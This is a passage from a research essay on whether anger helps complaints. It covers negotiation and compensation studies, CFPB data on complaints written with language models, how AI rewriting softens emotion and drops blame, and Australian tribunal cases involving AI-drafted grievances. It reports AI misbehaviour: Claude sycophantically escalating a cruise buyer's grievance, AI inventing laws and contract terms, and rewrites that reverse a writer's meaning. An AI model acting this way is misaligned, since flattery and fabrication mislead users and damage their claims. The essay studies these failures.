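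But anger did no detectable harm when the respondent already had a bad reputation on eBay, though it produced no statistically reliable increase in settlements either. Friedman and colleagues suggest that these respondents did not fight back because they were vulnerable, since another poor rating could lose them business. This resembles Sinaceur and Tiedens's finding on poor alternatives. Friedman and colleagues also accept a simpler explanation, that people with bad reputations may have known they were partly to blame.

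For someone with a justified complaint, the study has two weaknesses. First, settlement meant that both sides accepted the mediator's proposal, and the researchers did not measure whether it gave the filer what they deserved. In one case, a seller offered a full refund only if the buyer withdrew her bad feedback. If she agreed, later buyers would lose a warning. Second, the 93 cases without a reply are the ones most like the tenant's. Anger may be a poor way to reach agreement with someone who is already talking but still help get an answer from someone who is not, and the study cannot show whether it does.

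### Explanations, demands and commands

Friedman and colleagues separately recorded whether each side showed willingness to resolve the dispute, for instance by suggesting a solution. Only 4% of filers did so in their opening comments. Those who did were more likely to get a constructive reply and to settle. An assistant could easily help with this, because many angry people describe at length what went wrong but forget to say what would fix it.

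A person can be firm and still be willing to resolve a dispute. One comment the researchers counted came from a buyer who offered to pay for the item and the eBay fees but refused to pay postage they considered excessive. Someone who makes a clear demand and rejects anything less has told the other side how to end the dispute. By contrast, the agent could provide the update requested in the soft rewrite without repairing anything.

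Several of the same researchers went on to study other features of the language in *Sticks and Stones* (Brett, Olekalns and colleagues, 2007), which analysed the text of 386 eBay disputes. Settlement was more likely when disputants explained how the problem came about, and less likely when they expressed negative emotions or gave commands. The researchers attributed this pattern to "face", the respect that people want from others, because explaining the problem protects the other side's face while giving commands attacks it.

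Even apart from any insults, these results favour the tenant's firm rewrite over the angry draft because it replaces a command with a polite request. "Get it fixed by the 27th" becomes "Please have it repaired by 27 November", with the same deadline and the same consequence if nothing happens. The rewrite also sets out the sequence of events. But both eBay studies are observational, and people with clear, simple cases may find it easier both to explain themselves and to settle.

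### What angry customers received

Complaints to a company differ from disputes between eBay users because an employee decides how much of the company's money to pay out. Glikson, Rees and colleagues, in *When and Why a Squeakier Wheel Gets More Grease* (2019), studied how the strength of a customer's anger affects that decision. They expected the effect to depend on power distance, the degree to which people accept inequalities of power and status as legitimate.

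In one experiment, 157 business students in Israel, where power distance is low, and Singapore, where it is high, played bank employees. Each read a complaint from a male customer charged a quarterly commission of 1.3%, more than the bank's representative had promised. In both versions of the complaint, he said he was really angry and asked for a lower commission and compensation. The more intense version added exclamation marks, "How dare you!" and a demand for action "immediately". The students saw a list of recent payouts and decided how much to give him.

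| Where the students were | Milder anger | More intense anger |
|---|---|---|
| Israel | $132 | $259 |
| Singapore | $218 | $76 |

Adding some punctuation and a few words nearly doubled the customer's compensation in one country and cut it by about two thirds in the other, although his loss and the promise the bank had broken were the same in every case. That is uncomfortable for anyone who thinks compensation should depend on the facts. An assistant that always calms complaints, or always sharpens them, will therefore cost some of its users money.

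National differences between students could have many causes, so the researchers repeated the experiment with 131 MBA students in the United States and measured how much inequality in power each one accepted. The pattern was the same. Students who accepted less inequality paid the more intense customer more, partly because he seemed threatening, while those who accepted more inequality paid him less, as in Singapore.

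The measure of threat included whether the customer was threatening, and whether he was likely to harm the company's reputation and tell others about the complaint. A customer can make those consequences for the company just as clear in a calm letter. In a final experiment, the researchers reduced the perceived threat, and participants low in power distance then paid more to the customer with milder anger. So intense anger seems to have worked largely as a sign of trouble to come. The tenant's mention of the council is a more precise sign of such trouble.

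The experiments have clear limits. The participants were mostly students spending imaginary money, with no manager to question their decisions. Every customer was angry, so the experiments compared degrees of anger and did not test a calm complaint. Tone would also matter less at companies whose payment rules leave employees little discretion.

### Calming customers without compensating them

Companies have their own reasons to soothe angry customers. In *Complaint De-Escalation Strategies on Social Media*, Herhausen, Grewal and colleagues (2022) ran three field studies and three experiments on how firms answer public complaints. They focused on customers in a state of high arousal, such as anger, and tested two tactics borrowed from crisis negotiation. "Active listening" meant matching the style of the customer's language, and "empathy" meant using words that show an understanding of the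 customer's feelings.

Active listening and empathy both made customers more likely to express gratitude, which was the researchers' measure of success. In the field data, a 1% increase in active listening raised the probability of gratitude by up to 14%, and a 1% increase in empathy raised it by up to 90%. Gratitude increased even when the company provided no "actual recovery", meaning it neither fixed the problem nor made up for the loss.

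That result is attractive for the firm. But gratitude, like the drop in anger in the calming experiments, does not show whether customers got a remedy or whether calmer customers were better compensated. Glikson and colleagues did measure compensation in their experiments, and less angry customers got more than angrier ones in Singapore but less in Israel.

Herhausen and colleagues say de-escalation should come before or accompany other efforts to put things right, not replace them. In their own summary, the American Marketing Association's *How Companies Can De-Escalate Angry Customer Complaints on Social Media* (2022), they say that firms may sometimes do better to solve the problem first and calm the customer afterwards. This seems plainly right for a double bank charge, because refunding the money takes a few minutes and removes the cause of the anger.

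Firms also try to limit how many people see a complaint. The American Marketing Association's *Why You Shouldn't Hug Your Haters on Social Media* (2021) describes a "closed" strategy, in which a firm answers most complaints with one public message inviting the customer to continue in private. This may be sensible, since customers should not post account details in public, but it also removes the audience, and with it some of the threat that made employees pay more in the compensation experiments. A customer who accepts can protect herself by asking for a reference number and a decision date, and can say that she will post again if the date passes.

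### Who pays more for showing anger

All the complaints in the bank experiments came from a man, so the results don't show whether the Israeli students would also have given an extra $127 to a woman who used exclamation marks. Research on anger at work gives some reason to doubt it. In three experiments in *Can an Angry Woman Get Ahead?*, Brescoll and Uhlmann (2008) found that both men and women gave less status to angry professional women than to angry professional men, whether the woman was a trainee or a chief executive. Participants tended to explain a man's anger by his circumstances and a woman's by her character, for instance by saying that she was out of control.

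Research suggests that this penalty varies with a woman's race. Motro, Evans and colleagues found in *Race and reactions to women's expressions of anger at work* (2022) that observers were especially inclined to attribute a Black woman's anger to her personality, which led them to rate her performance and leadership lower. They attribute this to the "angry Black woman" stereotype, which makes observers less likely to look for a cause in what happened to her.

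Seeking a refund is different from seeking status at work, since a bank employee who never meets a customer again has less reason to judge her character. But compensation may still depend on who is complaining. Cummings and Seitchik (2020), in *The differential treatment of women during service recovery*, start from evidence that female customers often face discrimination, and link the compensation people receive after a service failure to how much social power they seem to have. If that link holds, a woman may have to choose between a calm complaint that looks easy to refuse and an angry one that counts against her. This is close to the forced choice that Srinivasan called affective injustice.

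Brescoll and Uhlmann also found that the difference between men and women disappeared when participants learned of an external reason for the woman's anger. A woman writing a complaint can give that reason in the same sentence as the feeling: "I am angry because nobody came on either of the days you promised." An assistant that keeps "I am angry" but shortens the list of missed visits would remove the part that protects her. Softening her letter more than a man's would be no better, because it would avoid the penalty by weakening her complaint.

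### When anger helped and when it hurt

| Condition | Anger helped | Anger hurt or did not help |
|---|---|---|
| Target's position if talks fail | Poor | Good |
| Respondent's reputation on eBay | No clear benefit at any level | Hurt if the reputation was good, no clear effect if it was bad |
| Strength of the anger in negotiations | Moderate | Intense |
| Object of the anger | An offer | A person |
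| Sincerity | Felt | Faked, if the target noticed |
| Subject of the conflict | Money and other interests | Values |
| Employee's attitude to inequality | Low acceptance, if the customer seemed threatening | High acceptance |

The tenant knows little about several of these conditions, such as how the agent feels about hierarchy or how much a complaint to the council would affect the agency. The tenant can control how strong the anger is, what it is about and whether it is sincere. The tenant could satisfy all three conditions by adding a sentence to the firm rewrite: "I am angry that I have been left without heating for 19 days after two broken appointments." This sentence is moderate, true and about the failure rather than the agent's character.

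It is uncertain whether that sentence would get the boiler repaired sooner. The experiments in which anger helped mostly involved students who could not leave the negotiation, while the real eBay disputes suggest a small risk that the agent will reply angrily. Including the sentence makes more sense if the agent has ignored earlier polite letters, because there is less cooperation to lose. It makes less sense if the agent has already offered a repair date and the tenant only needs to accept it and ask for the rent reduction.

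## Consumer complaints written with language models

Many people now use language models, the technology behind chat assistants, to draft or edit their complaints. Shin, Kim and Shin (2026), in *The adoption and efficacy of large language models*, examined 1,134,512 complaints that customers of US financial companies filed between March 2015 and March 2024. Customers whose complaints looked AI-written got a favourable outcome more often, and experiments suggest that better wording was part of the reason. The researchers never varied anger on its own, so it is unknown whether removing it helped.

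### Complaints to a US regulator

The complaints went to the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a federal agency that forwards each one to the company and records the response. Consumers did not have to say whether they had used AI, so Shin and colleagues ran the complaints through a commercial detector, which estimates how likely it is that a model helped write a text. They counted a complaint as AI-written if it scored 99% or more and as human-written if it scored 5% or less. An earlier version of the paper, *The Adoption and Efficacy of Large Language Models* (2025), names the detector as Winston AI and reports that a rival product agreed with it 94.1% of the time.

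Complaints written before OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 served as a check on the detector, since almost nobody could have used a model to write them. The detector flagged close to none of these. By March 2024 it was flagging 9.8% of complaints. The true share was probably higher, since a complaint in which AI had only tidied a few sentences would be unlikely to score 99%.

After ChatGPT's release, companies gave relief for 49.3% of AI-written complaints and 39.9% of human-written ones. Relief could be money or another benefit, such as easier mortgage terms. The records don't show whether customers got what they asked for, or whether they deserved it.

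This gap of 9.4 percentage points shrank by roughly half once Shin and colleagues controlled for the date and about 200 types of issue, so much of it had little to do with AI. Some of the rest may reflect which companies people complained about. *From Complaint Narratives to Monetary Relief* (2026), a separate analysis of CFPB complaints, found that the company's identity was one of the strongest predictors of the outcome. Shin and colleagues controlled for the financial product and the issue, but do not list the company among their controls. If AI users complained more about companies that grant relief readily, they would have done better regardless of how they wrote their complaints.

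The measure of relief is also flawed, because two credit bureaus that did the same thing for a customer may have recorded it differently. In June 2026 the CFPB said that the national credit bureaus had not been reporting their responses uniformly, and credit reports draw more CFPB complaints than any other subject.

### Separating AI from the people who use it

People who use AI to complain may differ from other complainants in ways that no database records, such as being more persistent or having weaker cases. Ideally, researchers would assign AI assistance at random. Shin and colleagues could not do that for past complaints, so they used instrumental variables, a standard substitute in economics.

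Suppose a researcher wants to know whether evening classes raise wages. Comparing students with non-students is misleading because ambitious workers may be more likely to take classes and would have earned more anyway. But some workers happen to live near a college. If living there affects wages only by making classes easier to attend, a wage difference between workers who live near the college and those who live far away must come from the classes. Distance from the college is then an instrument.

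Shin and colleagues used two instrumental variables, both measured in the complainant's zip code before ChatGPT existed. The first was the share of households with internet access, which makes AI easier to use. The second was the share of residents who speak a language other than English at home, since they may have more reason to want help with writing. Complaints from zip codes where either share was high were more likely to be AI-written.

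The researchers first predicted each complaint's chance of being AI-written from the two instruments, along with local income and education, the month, the state, the product and the issue. The gap between this prediction and the person's actual choice stands for unrecorded reasons for using AI, such as a lack of confidence in writing. They then estimated how AI use affected relief, holding constant that gap, the other controls and a numerical summary of the complaint's content. AI use raised the chance of relief by an estimated 6.9 percentage points, with a 95% interval of 4.9 to 8.9.

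The estimate depends on the assumption that the two local characteristics affect relief only through the use of AI. This assumption would be false if, for example, companies treated customers from immigrant neighbourhoods differently. Shin and colleagues think this unlikely, because complaint handlers concentrate on the customer's account and would probably not look up statistics about a zip code. They also tested the assumption on 624,588 complaints from January 2017 to October 2022, before ChatGPT was released. If the characteristics affected relief in some other way, they should have been linked to relief in that period too. Neither had a statistically significant link.

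That test is sensible, but it isn't enough to establish that the estimate is sound. Few complaints were AI-written even at the end, so differences between zip codes could change overall AI use only slightly. If those differences also affected relief directly, even an effect too small for the test to detect could distort the estimate. The test also cannot detect anything that changed after 2022, such as credit repair firms starting to file complaints in particular areas. In the 2025 version, the three researchers conceded that instruments cannot account for every hidden difference between people.

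The records also leave out people who thought about complaining and gave up. Shin and colleagues point out that AI may bring in complainants who would otherwise have stayed silent, but it may also put people off. Rose (2026), in *LeO*, reports research by the Legal Ombudsman, which handles complaints about lawyers in England and Wales. It found that people were using AI as informal "triage" before complaining, and that AI was more likely to steer them away from complaining than towards it. If assistants mostly talk people out of hopeless cases, that would save everyone time and make the remaining AI-written complaints more successful on average, even if the wording made no difference. If assistants also talk people out of good cases, a complaints database won't record those losses.

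### The same facts in better prose

Shin and colleagues also ran three preregistered experiments, which avoid these problems by keeping the facts the same. Participants imagined being in charge of handling complaints. Each read five complaints based on real ones from the CFPB and rated, from 1 to 7, how likely they would be to offer money. Some complaints were in the customer's own words, and ChatGPT had edited the others to make them clearer, more coherent or more professional. No participant saw two versions of the same complaint.

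| Experiment | Participants | Complaints | Rise in rating after editing | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 301 adults | 20 originals, each with three edited versions | 0.31 | 0.14 to 0.48 |
| 2 | 303 people with a degree and work experience in finance | Same | 0.32 | 0.16 to 0.49 |
| 3 | 406 people with work experience in finance | 50 originals, each with a version edited for clarity and similar in length | 0.17 | 0.04 to 0.31 |

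For comparison, 216 people in a pilot study rated real complaints written before 2022, half of which had won money from the company. They rated the successful complaints about half a point higher (0.53, after adjusting for how generously each person rated). In the first two experiments, editing raised ratings by more than half that much, which is a lot for a change that adds no facts.

The smaller rise in the third experiment may mean that extra length helped the edited complaints in the other two. But the third experiment also used different complaints and edited them only for clarity, so the comparison is rough. As in the bank experiments by Glikson and colleagues, participants gave away imaginary money.

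### Professional wording and anger

In another pilot, 212 people imagined writing to get money from a financial institution and rated how much they intended to improve each of ten features of a complaint. Clarity had the highest average rating (3.78), followed by coherence and professionalism (3.71). People were less interested in sounding more assertive (3.05) or more polite (2.86). An assistant that puts politeness first therefore has the wrong priorities for most people seeking a refund. Shin and colleagues edited complaints only for the three most popular features, so they did not test the effects of politeness or assertiveness.

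When ChatGPT edited complaints for any one of three qualities, 490 other people rated them higher on all three. Complaints edited only for clarity rose from 4.16 to 5.86 on professionalism. A user who asks for a clearer letter therefore also gets a more professional one, and a letter probably couldn't improve that much while keeping its insults and words in all capitals.

The editing may have removed a good deal of anger, but the researchers did not ask anyone how angry the complaints seemed. Readers may have paid more because the edited complaints were easier to follow, because they were calmer, or both. A better test would use four versions of each complaint, covering every combination of clear or muddled writing and angry or calm tone. If the clear, angry version did as well as the clear, calm one, assistants could leave the anger in. The angry version might even do better with some readers,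 as exclamation marks did with the Israeli students in the bank experiment.

These results don't support the tenant's soft rewrite, because nothing in the experiments resembled a letter that had lost its dates and its demand.

### How recipients treat AI-written complaints now

In March 2024, the last month of the CFPB data, fewer than one in ten complaints appeared to be AI-written. Shin and colleagues doubt that companies were systematically checking for AI writing, but warn that they may start to take such complaints less seriously as they become common. No later study has repeated their comparison of outcomes, though people who receive complaints have since described the ones they get.

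*Using AI to write complaint letters?* (Couch-Friedman, 2026) is the most critical source on AI-written complaints. Couch-Friedman is an ombudsman columnist for the travel website The Points Guy, where readers send her disputes they could not resolve themselves. She writes that AI-written complaints often sound like aggressive legal briefs, cite laws that do not exist, allege fraud and demand far too much money. Companies often ignore these complaints, and some travellers risk being blacklisted.

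One of Couch-Friedman's cases involves a passenger who bought a $25,000 ring on a cruise and regretted it the day she left the ship. She gave Claude her documents, a photograph and her memories of what the sales staff had said. Claude told her that she had overpaid and was a victim of "predatory sales practices", and advised her to dispute the charge with her credit card company, which she did. Couch-Friedman thinks the passenger just had buyer's remorse, which is no ground for breaking a contract. Claude had added to her grievance instead of calming her down, as we would expect if it were being sycophantic.

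Couch-Friedman hears from people whose complaints have already failed, so her experience can't show how often AI-written complaints succeed. Her account is compatible with the CFPB study, because ChatGPT's edits in the experiments kept the customer's facts, whereas the letters she describes contain laws and accusations the customer never supplied. Those letters resemble the escalated version of the tenant's letter. She also objects to hard deadlines, though the FTC's sample letter includes one.

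British reports are more balanced. According to Which?, a consumer organisation, the Financial Ombudsman Service found that AI had written or heavily assisted up to a third of a sample of recent complaints. Staff spent a long time checking some of them for invented or misquoted laws, which delayed decisions for everybody. Some people answered a six-page provisional decision with more than 200 pages. The service said companies were seeing similar trends, but described them as an emerging risk rather than a major operational problem. It also said that AI can help people explain themselves, especially some vulnerable and neurodivergent consumers. In *The five-minute complaint and the five-day investigation*, Buck (2026) likewise accepts that AI helps people express legitimate concerns, but says the results can look far more authoritative than their evidence justifies. Buck is the chief executive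 of a financial firm, and such firms have to pay for the investigations.

The CFPB has also become warier. Orrick (2026), a law firm's summary of the agency's report on 2025, says the agency attributed a surge in complaints partly to language models and AI agents that let "bad actors" submit duplicate and spurious complaints. American Banker's *CFPB warns consumers about filing credit bureau disputes* describes new warnings on the complaint website and a requirement that people attest that their submissions are true. The credit bureaus had lobbied against what they called "meritless" and robot-generated complaints. A consumer advocate quoted in National Mortgage News' *CFPB accused of siding with credit bureaus on complaints* replied that the numbers reflect real mistakes in credit reports, which the agency was helping the industry to hide. Both sides may be partly right, since a person with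 a real error on their credit report can submit the same AI-written complaint more than once.

Some public bodies now tell people how to use AI when they complain. The Ombudsman of Western Australia says it may ask people to rewrite a complaint in their own words if it detects AI, and offers a prompt with a space for what the person wants to happen. Croydon Council (2026), in London, gives residents prompts for complaints about the council itself. One is for a "clear, polite complaint" that uses only the information the resident has provided, which is a good protection against invented facts. Another excludes legal references and arguments. This keeps out imaginary laws, but it could also keep out a real one that the council has broken. A resident who has found and checked the right rule would do better to include it.

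### What models change when they rewrite

The researchers kept the facts constant in the CFPB experiments. Ordinary users have no such safeguard, and several studies have measured what models change when people ask for help with writing.

*How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions* (Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026) is the most informative paper on emotion. In its main study, 1,501 British adults wrote paragraphs about political proposals. One of three AI models then produced its own version, working from the writer's paragraph, from bullet points or only from a rating of agreement with the proposal. Writers could edit the result. About 10,000 readers, who did not know AI was involved, rated the paragraphs.

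On scales from 0 to 100, the AI versions made writers seem less angry (by 3.7 points) and more optimistic (by 9.6), but also more confident (by 7.8) and more extreme (by 4.5). So a model can make a text less angry and its position stronger at the same time, as in the firm version of the tenant's letter. The overall changes shrank but did not disappear when the model had the writer's full paragraph.

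Writers edited only 23% of the AI paragraphs and preferred the AI version to their own in 63% of cases, although they said they disliked the idea of AI changing how their opinions and emotions came across. Warning them about such changes made no reliable difference, and in a later study neither did instructing the model to preserve the writer's position. It is therefore sound to advise a tenant to check the letter before sending it, but many people will not do so.

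Other studies also found that rewriting softened emotion. In *From Notepad AI to Social Media*, Hasan, Soumik and Shahid (2026) had a small model rewrite more than 30,000 toxic or hateful posts in several styles. In about 57% of the posts, a formal style changed the main emotion that a classifier detected, often from anger to a milder one. Hasan and colleagues welcome this because the posts were abusive, but a complaint is supposed to convey displeasure. In *Can "AI" Be a Doctor?* (2026), GPT-5 rephrased medical answers, and the share with a "very negative" tone fell from 40% to 22% in one collection and from 28% to zero in another.

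Counting emotional words gives a different result. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (Abdulhai, White and colleagues, 2026) compared human and AI revisions of 86 student essays about self-driving cars and found more emotional words, both positive and negative, in the AI versions. The results can differ because a word count includes every kind of emotion. The tenant's soft letter contains "hope" and "grateful", but it is no angrier than the original. A developer who wants to know whether an assistant preserves anger should ask readers instead of counting words.

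#### Stance and meaning

Abdulhai and colleagues also asked 100 people to write an essay on whether money leads to happiness. The share of essays that took no side was 68.9% higher among people who let a model write much of the text than among people who had no AI. The researchers randomly assigned access to the model, but participants chose how much to use it, so people without strong opinions may have relied on it most.

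This seems to contradict the finding that AI made political opinions seem more extreme. The results may differ because the political writers had to state their position first, whereas the essay writers could leave the model to work one out. An assistant told only to "write to my letting agent about the heating" has to guess what the tenant wants, and may only ask the agent for an update.

A language model can change the meaning of a text even when asked only to correct its grammar. One student in the essay collection wrote that America was perhaps not ready for self-driving cars, because "the perks do not outweigh the persistent cons". A model asked to fix only the grammar kept the conclusion but reversed the reason, writing that "the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits". A similar error in a complaint could turn a fee the bank had agreed to refund into one the customer had agreed to pay.

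These results also make the CFPB study harder to interpret. Shin and colleagues controlled for the content of real complaints using a numerical summary from a small language model, and took the remaining benefit of AI use as a sign that presentation matters. Abdulhai and colleagues used the same model to measure meaning and found that AI revisions moved essays in a common direction. Because the summary shifts when AI edits a text, it cannot cleanly separate what someone says from how they say it. Some customers may have done better because the AI prompted them for a date or an account number. The experiments are better evidence that wording alone can help.

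#### Blame

None of these studies measured whether rewriting changes who gets the blame. The closest evidence is *Voice Under Revision* (van Nuenen, 2026), in which three leading models (GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro) rewrote 300 personal stories. The rewritten stories used words such as "because" and "therefore" less often and abstract nouns such as "situation" more often. First-person pronouns fell by 9%. The rewritten stories also contained fewer events told as they happened ("I walked", "I saw") and more hindsight.

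The models removed almost exactly what a complaint needs. "I waited in on the 17th because you promised me an engineer, and nobody came" includes a witness, a cause and a person responsible. "The situation regarding the appointments has been frustrating" includes a feeling but none of those three things. The word "mix-up" in the tenant's soft letter also leaves them out.

Asking the models to preserve the author's voice reduced the overall changes by about a third and almost stopped the loss of events, but causal words still declined. A user who wants to keep the blame in a complaint would probably do better to name what has to stay, such as the dates, the promise, the person who made it and the demand, than to ask the assistant to keep their voice. Van Nuenen's stories were not complaints, however, and models may preserve who did what more reliably when told that the text is a complaint.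 Researchers could test this by running a few hundred real complaints through current models and counting how many still named the responsible party and the remedy.

### Who gains from better wording

Shin and colleagues found signs that AI most helps the people who most need it. In the months after ChatGPT's release, AI-written complaints were most common in areas where many residents speak a language other than English at home. Unrecorded factors that led people to use AI were also associated with a lower chance of relief, which suggests that these people would have done worse than similar complainants without it. The researchers call AI an "equalizer", but they inferred this from a statistical model and did not follow disadvantaged customers individually, so the same doubts apply to it as to the 6.9 points.

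In the political writing study, AI made writers seem more educated, richer and much more likely to be native English speakers, with larger changes for people whose own writing was weaker. Readers also trusted AI-assisted writers more. AI may therefore help customers with little English partly by making them sound like people whom staff take more seriously.

A complaint that makes its writer sound privileged can also hide a need. Barnet Council's *Using AI to help you with your complaint* warns that AI can mask people's vulnerabilities and that their genuine concerns sometimes get lost. A disabled tenant whose letter reads like a solicitor's may get a prompt reply but no temporary heater, because the agent can't tell from the letter that the cold is dangerous for her.

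Shin and colleagues propose that regulators build AI help into their complaint websites, and that agencies audit companies to check whether complaints with similar facts get similar treatment, however well they are written. The audit would address unequal treatment more directly than the AI help. A regulator could send a company complaints from invented customers that describe the same wrong, evidence and demand in polished, plain or clumsy prose. It could also vary how angry the complaints are, which would finally separate the effect of anger from the effect of clear writing.

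Existing records would be harder to use, since no two real complaints have identical facts and companies do not classify their responses consistently. An auditor would also need to rate a complaint's wording separately from its merits. The auditor could follow *Same Facts, Different Remedy* (2026), a study of AI decisions about bank complaints, which instructs the rater to score features such as coherence and the insistence of the demands without judging whether the complaint is justified. If a company uses software to decide complaints, an auditor could run hundreds of versions of one complaint through it.

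Companies can fairly reply that a confusing letter may leave out something they need to know. An audit should therefore count a request for the missing detail as good treatment and a rejection for lack of clarity as bad. The CFPB's recent changes do little for people who struggle to write. An expert quoted in National Mortgage News' *Experts weigh whether CFPB database tweaks help or hurt* warned that the changes could affect vulnerable people who already face barriers. Three pages of instructions are a much larger obstacle for a customer who needed help writing the complaint than for a credit repair firm with automated software.

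## Workplace grievances written with AI

Employees also use AI to write complaints to their employers, sometimes with worse results than in the consumer experiments. In several cases before Australia's workplace tribunal, AI seems to have made complaints longer, more accusatory or less accurate. These cases suggest that exaggerating a legitimate grievance can weaken it as much as softening it, which is what critics of calming worry assistants will do.

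### A genuine complaint that the employer stopped answering

By mid-August 2026, the Fair Work Commission, a tribunal, had ordered a woman with a bullying complaint to stop using AI to write to her employer. Owens gives the fullest account in *Will Employment Tribunals Ban The Use Of AI?*. The Commission found evidence for parts of her complaint, including her allegations that defamatory emails about her had been circulated and that inappropriate records had been kept about her appearance. But her messages, which appeared to be AI-generated, had become long, repetitive and accusatory, and the employer had largely stopped replying, which the Commission called "unsurprising".

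The Commission also found her documents "replete with generalisations", according to BrightHR's *Should AI-written grievances be banned?* (2026). BrightHR, which sells HR services to employers, says the Commission upheld her complaints, while Owens says only that evidence supported aspects of them.

Defamatory emails are a specific wrong that an employer can investigate, and a complaint about them can be short. An invented employee might write:

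> On 4 and 11 March my supervisor emailed the whole team that I had falsified my timesheets. This is untrue, and I attach the timesheets. The bullying policy forbids spreading false rumours about colleagues. Please investigate, send the team a correction and tell me the outcome by 29 March. If I have not heard by then, I will apply to the Fair Work Commission.

This letter plainly accuses the supervisor, because a bullying complaint has to accuse someone. It includes all five substantive parts of a complaint and leaves out only the generalisations and repetition.

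Owens blames the employer's silence on both the volume and the tone of the woman's messages, but a single case cannot show how much each contributed. If the employer stopped replying because it could not find the allegations in the messages, the assistant should have cut them down. If the employer disliked being accused, shorter messages might have gone unanswered too, and its silence is harder to defend.

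Even if the silence was unsurprising, the employer had a complaint to investigate. Owens advises employers in this position to separate the factual allegations from the commentary, list the issues that need investigating, and ask the employee which matter most. She suggests that a short meeting may work better than several more rounds of letters. An employer that had done this might have found the emails and the records without a tribunal's help.

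The order may also disadvantage the woman. Some people use AI because they find it hard to put a complaint into words, and under such an order they would have to write unaided to an organisation with its own HR staff. A narrower order could have limited the length of her messages or required a list of her allegations, without restricting how she wrote them.

### A small complaint that grew

Marcus Wibmer, a senior Java developer, had worked at Fujifilm Data Management Solutions for more than a decade. According to Information Age's *Software developer loses case after using AI*, his dispute began in May 2025, when a colleague said his work had "caused more pain than gain". Wibmer replied "far q", which he later said was a typo for "far out", and asked for an apology. When the two met again, the colleague offered one, but Wibmer declined it.

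He then used AI to draft a series of emails to managers. The emails covered the dress code, sexual harassment, whistleblower protections, natural justice (the legal principle that people are entitled to a fair process) and a 2019 incident in which he said another colleague had tried to strike him. He also consulted ChatGPT on his phone during some meetings. Fujifilm dismissed him in August 2025, calling him "ungovernable", and the Commission found the dismissal fair. He tried to appeal, but according to FairWork Mate's *the Applicant v Fujifilm Data Management Solutions Pty Ltd*, the Commission's Full Bench refused permission because he had no arguable case that the decision was wrong.

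Tony Slevin, the Deputy President who decided the case, wrote that none of this would have happened if Wibmer had accepted the apology. He thought AI had given Wibmer "a false sense of security" about whether his emails were acceptable at work. That is plausible, because a weak allegation looks more reasonable in formal prose. But Wibmer said he had reviewed and edited the drafts, and he might have written equally combative emails without AI, though probably fewer and shorter ones.

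Calming this user would probably have helped him. He had asked for an apology and could have had one. An assistant that asked what he still wanted from his colleague might have saved his job. The same question would have helped the woman in the bullying case differently, by leading her back to the emails and the records. An assistant could have told the two disputes apart by asking what had happened and whether the other side had offered to put it right, but not by how angry the users sounded.

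Like the escalated version of the tenant's letter, Wibmer's emails could get past an assistant that checks only for angry language. Slevin complained that they "needlessly sought assurances of transparency, accountability, adherence to legal norms and company policies". Such requests contain no angry words, but a manager who receives several in a week may well feel under attack. This fits the British study of political writing, in which AI made people seem less angry but more confident and more extreme.

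Readers may also see hostility that the writer never intended. In Lawyers Weekly's *AI tools give rise to a new breed of employee complaints*, a law firm partner named Bare warns employers that AI-assisted letters can look adversarial when the complaint is fairly simple. An employee who asks for a "formal" letter may not realise that it reads like the opening of a lawsuit. The assistant could help by telling the employee how the letter is likely to come across before they send it.

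### Invented rights and a case won with AI

The main problem for another worker, an earthmoving plant operator named Hoverd in the Fair Work Commission's *FWC Bulletin* (2026), was an incorrect citation rather than tone. His employer wanted to change his shift, which ended at 4.30pm, to run from 7.30am to 6pm. He refused because of family and church commitments. He told the employer that clause 23.2 of the industry award, which sets minimum conditions, required majority consent for a finish after 5pm, but the award has no clause 23.2. He then resigned and argued that the employer had forced him out.

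Hoverd told the Commission that he had used AI to help organise and draft his submissions. He had also relied on AI to "extract" terms from his employment contract, but the terms were not in the contract, which was not especially long and which he had signed. He admitted this only when reminded at the hearing that he was giving sworn evidence. The Commission dismissed his claim, noting that he could have discussed the change with his employer or exercised his legal rights without resigning.

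The Commission also found that Hoverd had deliberately misrepresented facts about his job, so AI was not solely to blame. His case shows why a false legal claim can do more damage than an insult. He could have apologised for an insult and kept his job, but a worker who believes that the law is on his side may resign, and then has much less to bargain with. Hall & Wilcox's *Self-represented litigant makes an AI-generated claim* describes another case, in which a man who represented himself had to pay the supermarket chain Aldi's legal costs.

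AI helped an employee win in Baker v Macquarie University [2026] FWC 3054. Gregory Baker had taught the same computing subject at the university each semester since 2023 as a casual employee. He asked to become a permanent part-time employee under a law passed in 2024, and the university refused. Monash Lens' *An ‘AI legal team’ has won its first case* reports that he represented himself with the help of AI agents, and calls the result a rare win for access to justice. *Landmark AI victory in Fair Work Commission* (McNamara, 2026) reports that it was also the first judgment under the new law.

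Baker won because of the evidence about his employment, not the material AI had produced. Wolters Kluwer (2026) notes that he openly told the Commission how extensively he had used ChatGPT. Lander & Rogers' *Enterprise agreement classifications cannot constrain NES rights, Fair Work Commission confirms* considers the legal principle more significant for employers than his use of AI. The Commission had held in an earlier case that an agreement between an employer and its workforce cannot restrict employees' minimum rights under national law, and it applied that principle again in his.

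His success is weak evidence of how well AI would serve a typical angry employee. He taught computing and used a paid version of ChatGPT, so he was probably better than most people at directing it and spotting its mistakes. His dispute also depended on his working pattern and the meaning of a statute rather than on who had humiliated whom, so an assistant had less to exaggerate.

### Why more people are claiming

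On 24 August 2026 the Fair Work Commission published research by the consultancy Pivot on how people use AI in its cases. According to Human Resources Director's *Fair Work Commission sets new rules for AI use in cases*, Pivot did 18 interviews, surveyed 408 applicants (who bring cases) and 211 respondents (who answer them), and held workshops with Commission staff and others.

About 40% of the surveyed applicants had used generative AI to prepare or manage their case. About 77% of these users chose ChatGPT, and around 60% used a free version. Commission Members, who decide cases, reported signs of AI use by one or both parties in 50% to 75% of their cases in the six months to March 2026. This figure may be higher because it includes employers' use. Applicants may also have under-reported their use, since Pivot found they were more willing to disclose it when they believed nobody would hold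 it against them. Members may also sometimes mistake long-winded writing for AI writing.

Pivot described a range of users, from people who check the output and ask the AI to argue against their own case to people who accept fluent, confident answers at face value. It found the second group more likely to bring weak claims and expect too much money, and in some instances to cite cases that do not exist. This finding is useful to people who design assistants, because an assistant could offer to argue the other side unprompted. But it is only an association. People with weak cases may be more inclined to believe an encouraging answer, and sycophancy would make that answer more likely.

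The Commission's caseload grew by more than 70% in the three years to mid-2026. Its President, Justice Adam Hatcher, attributes this mainly to AI and not to changes in the labour market. Wolters Kluwer's *Beware of using AI when preparing FWC cases* (2026) summarises three ways in which Pivot thinks AI contributed:

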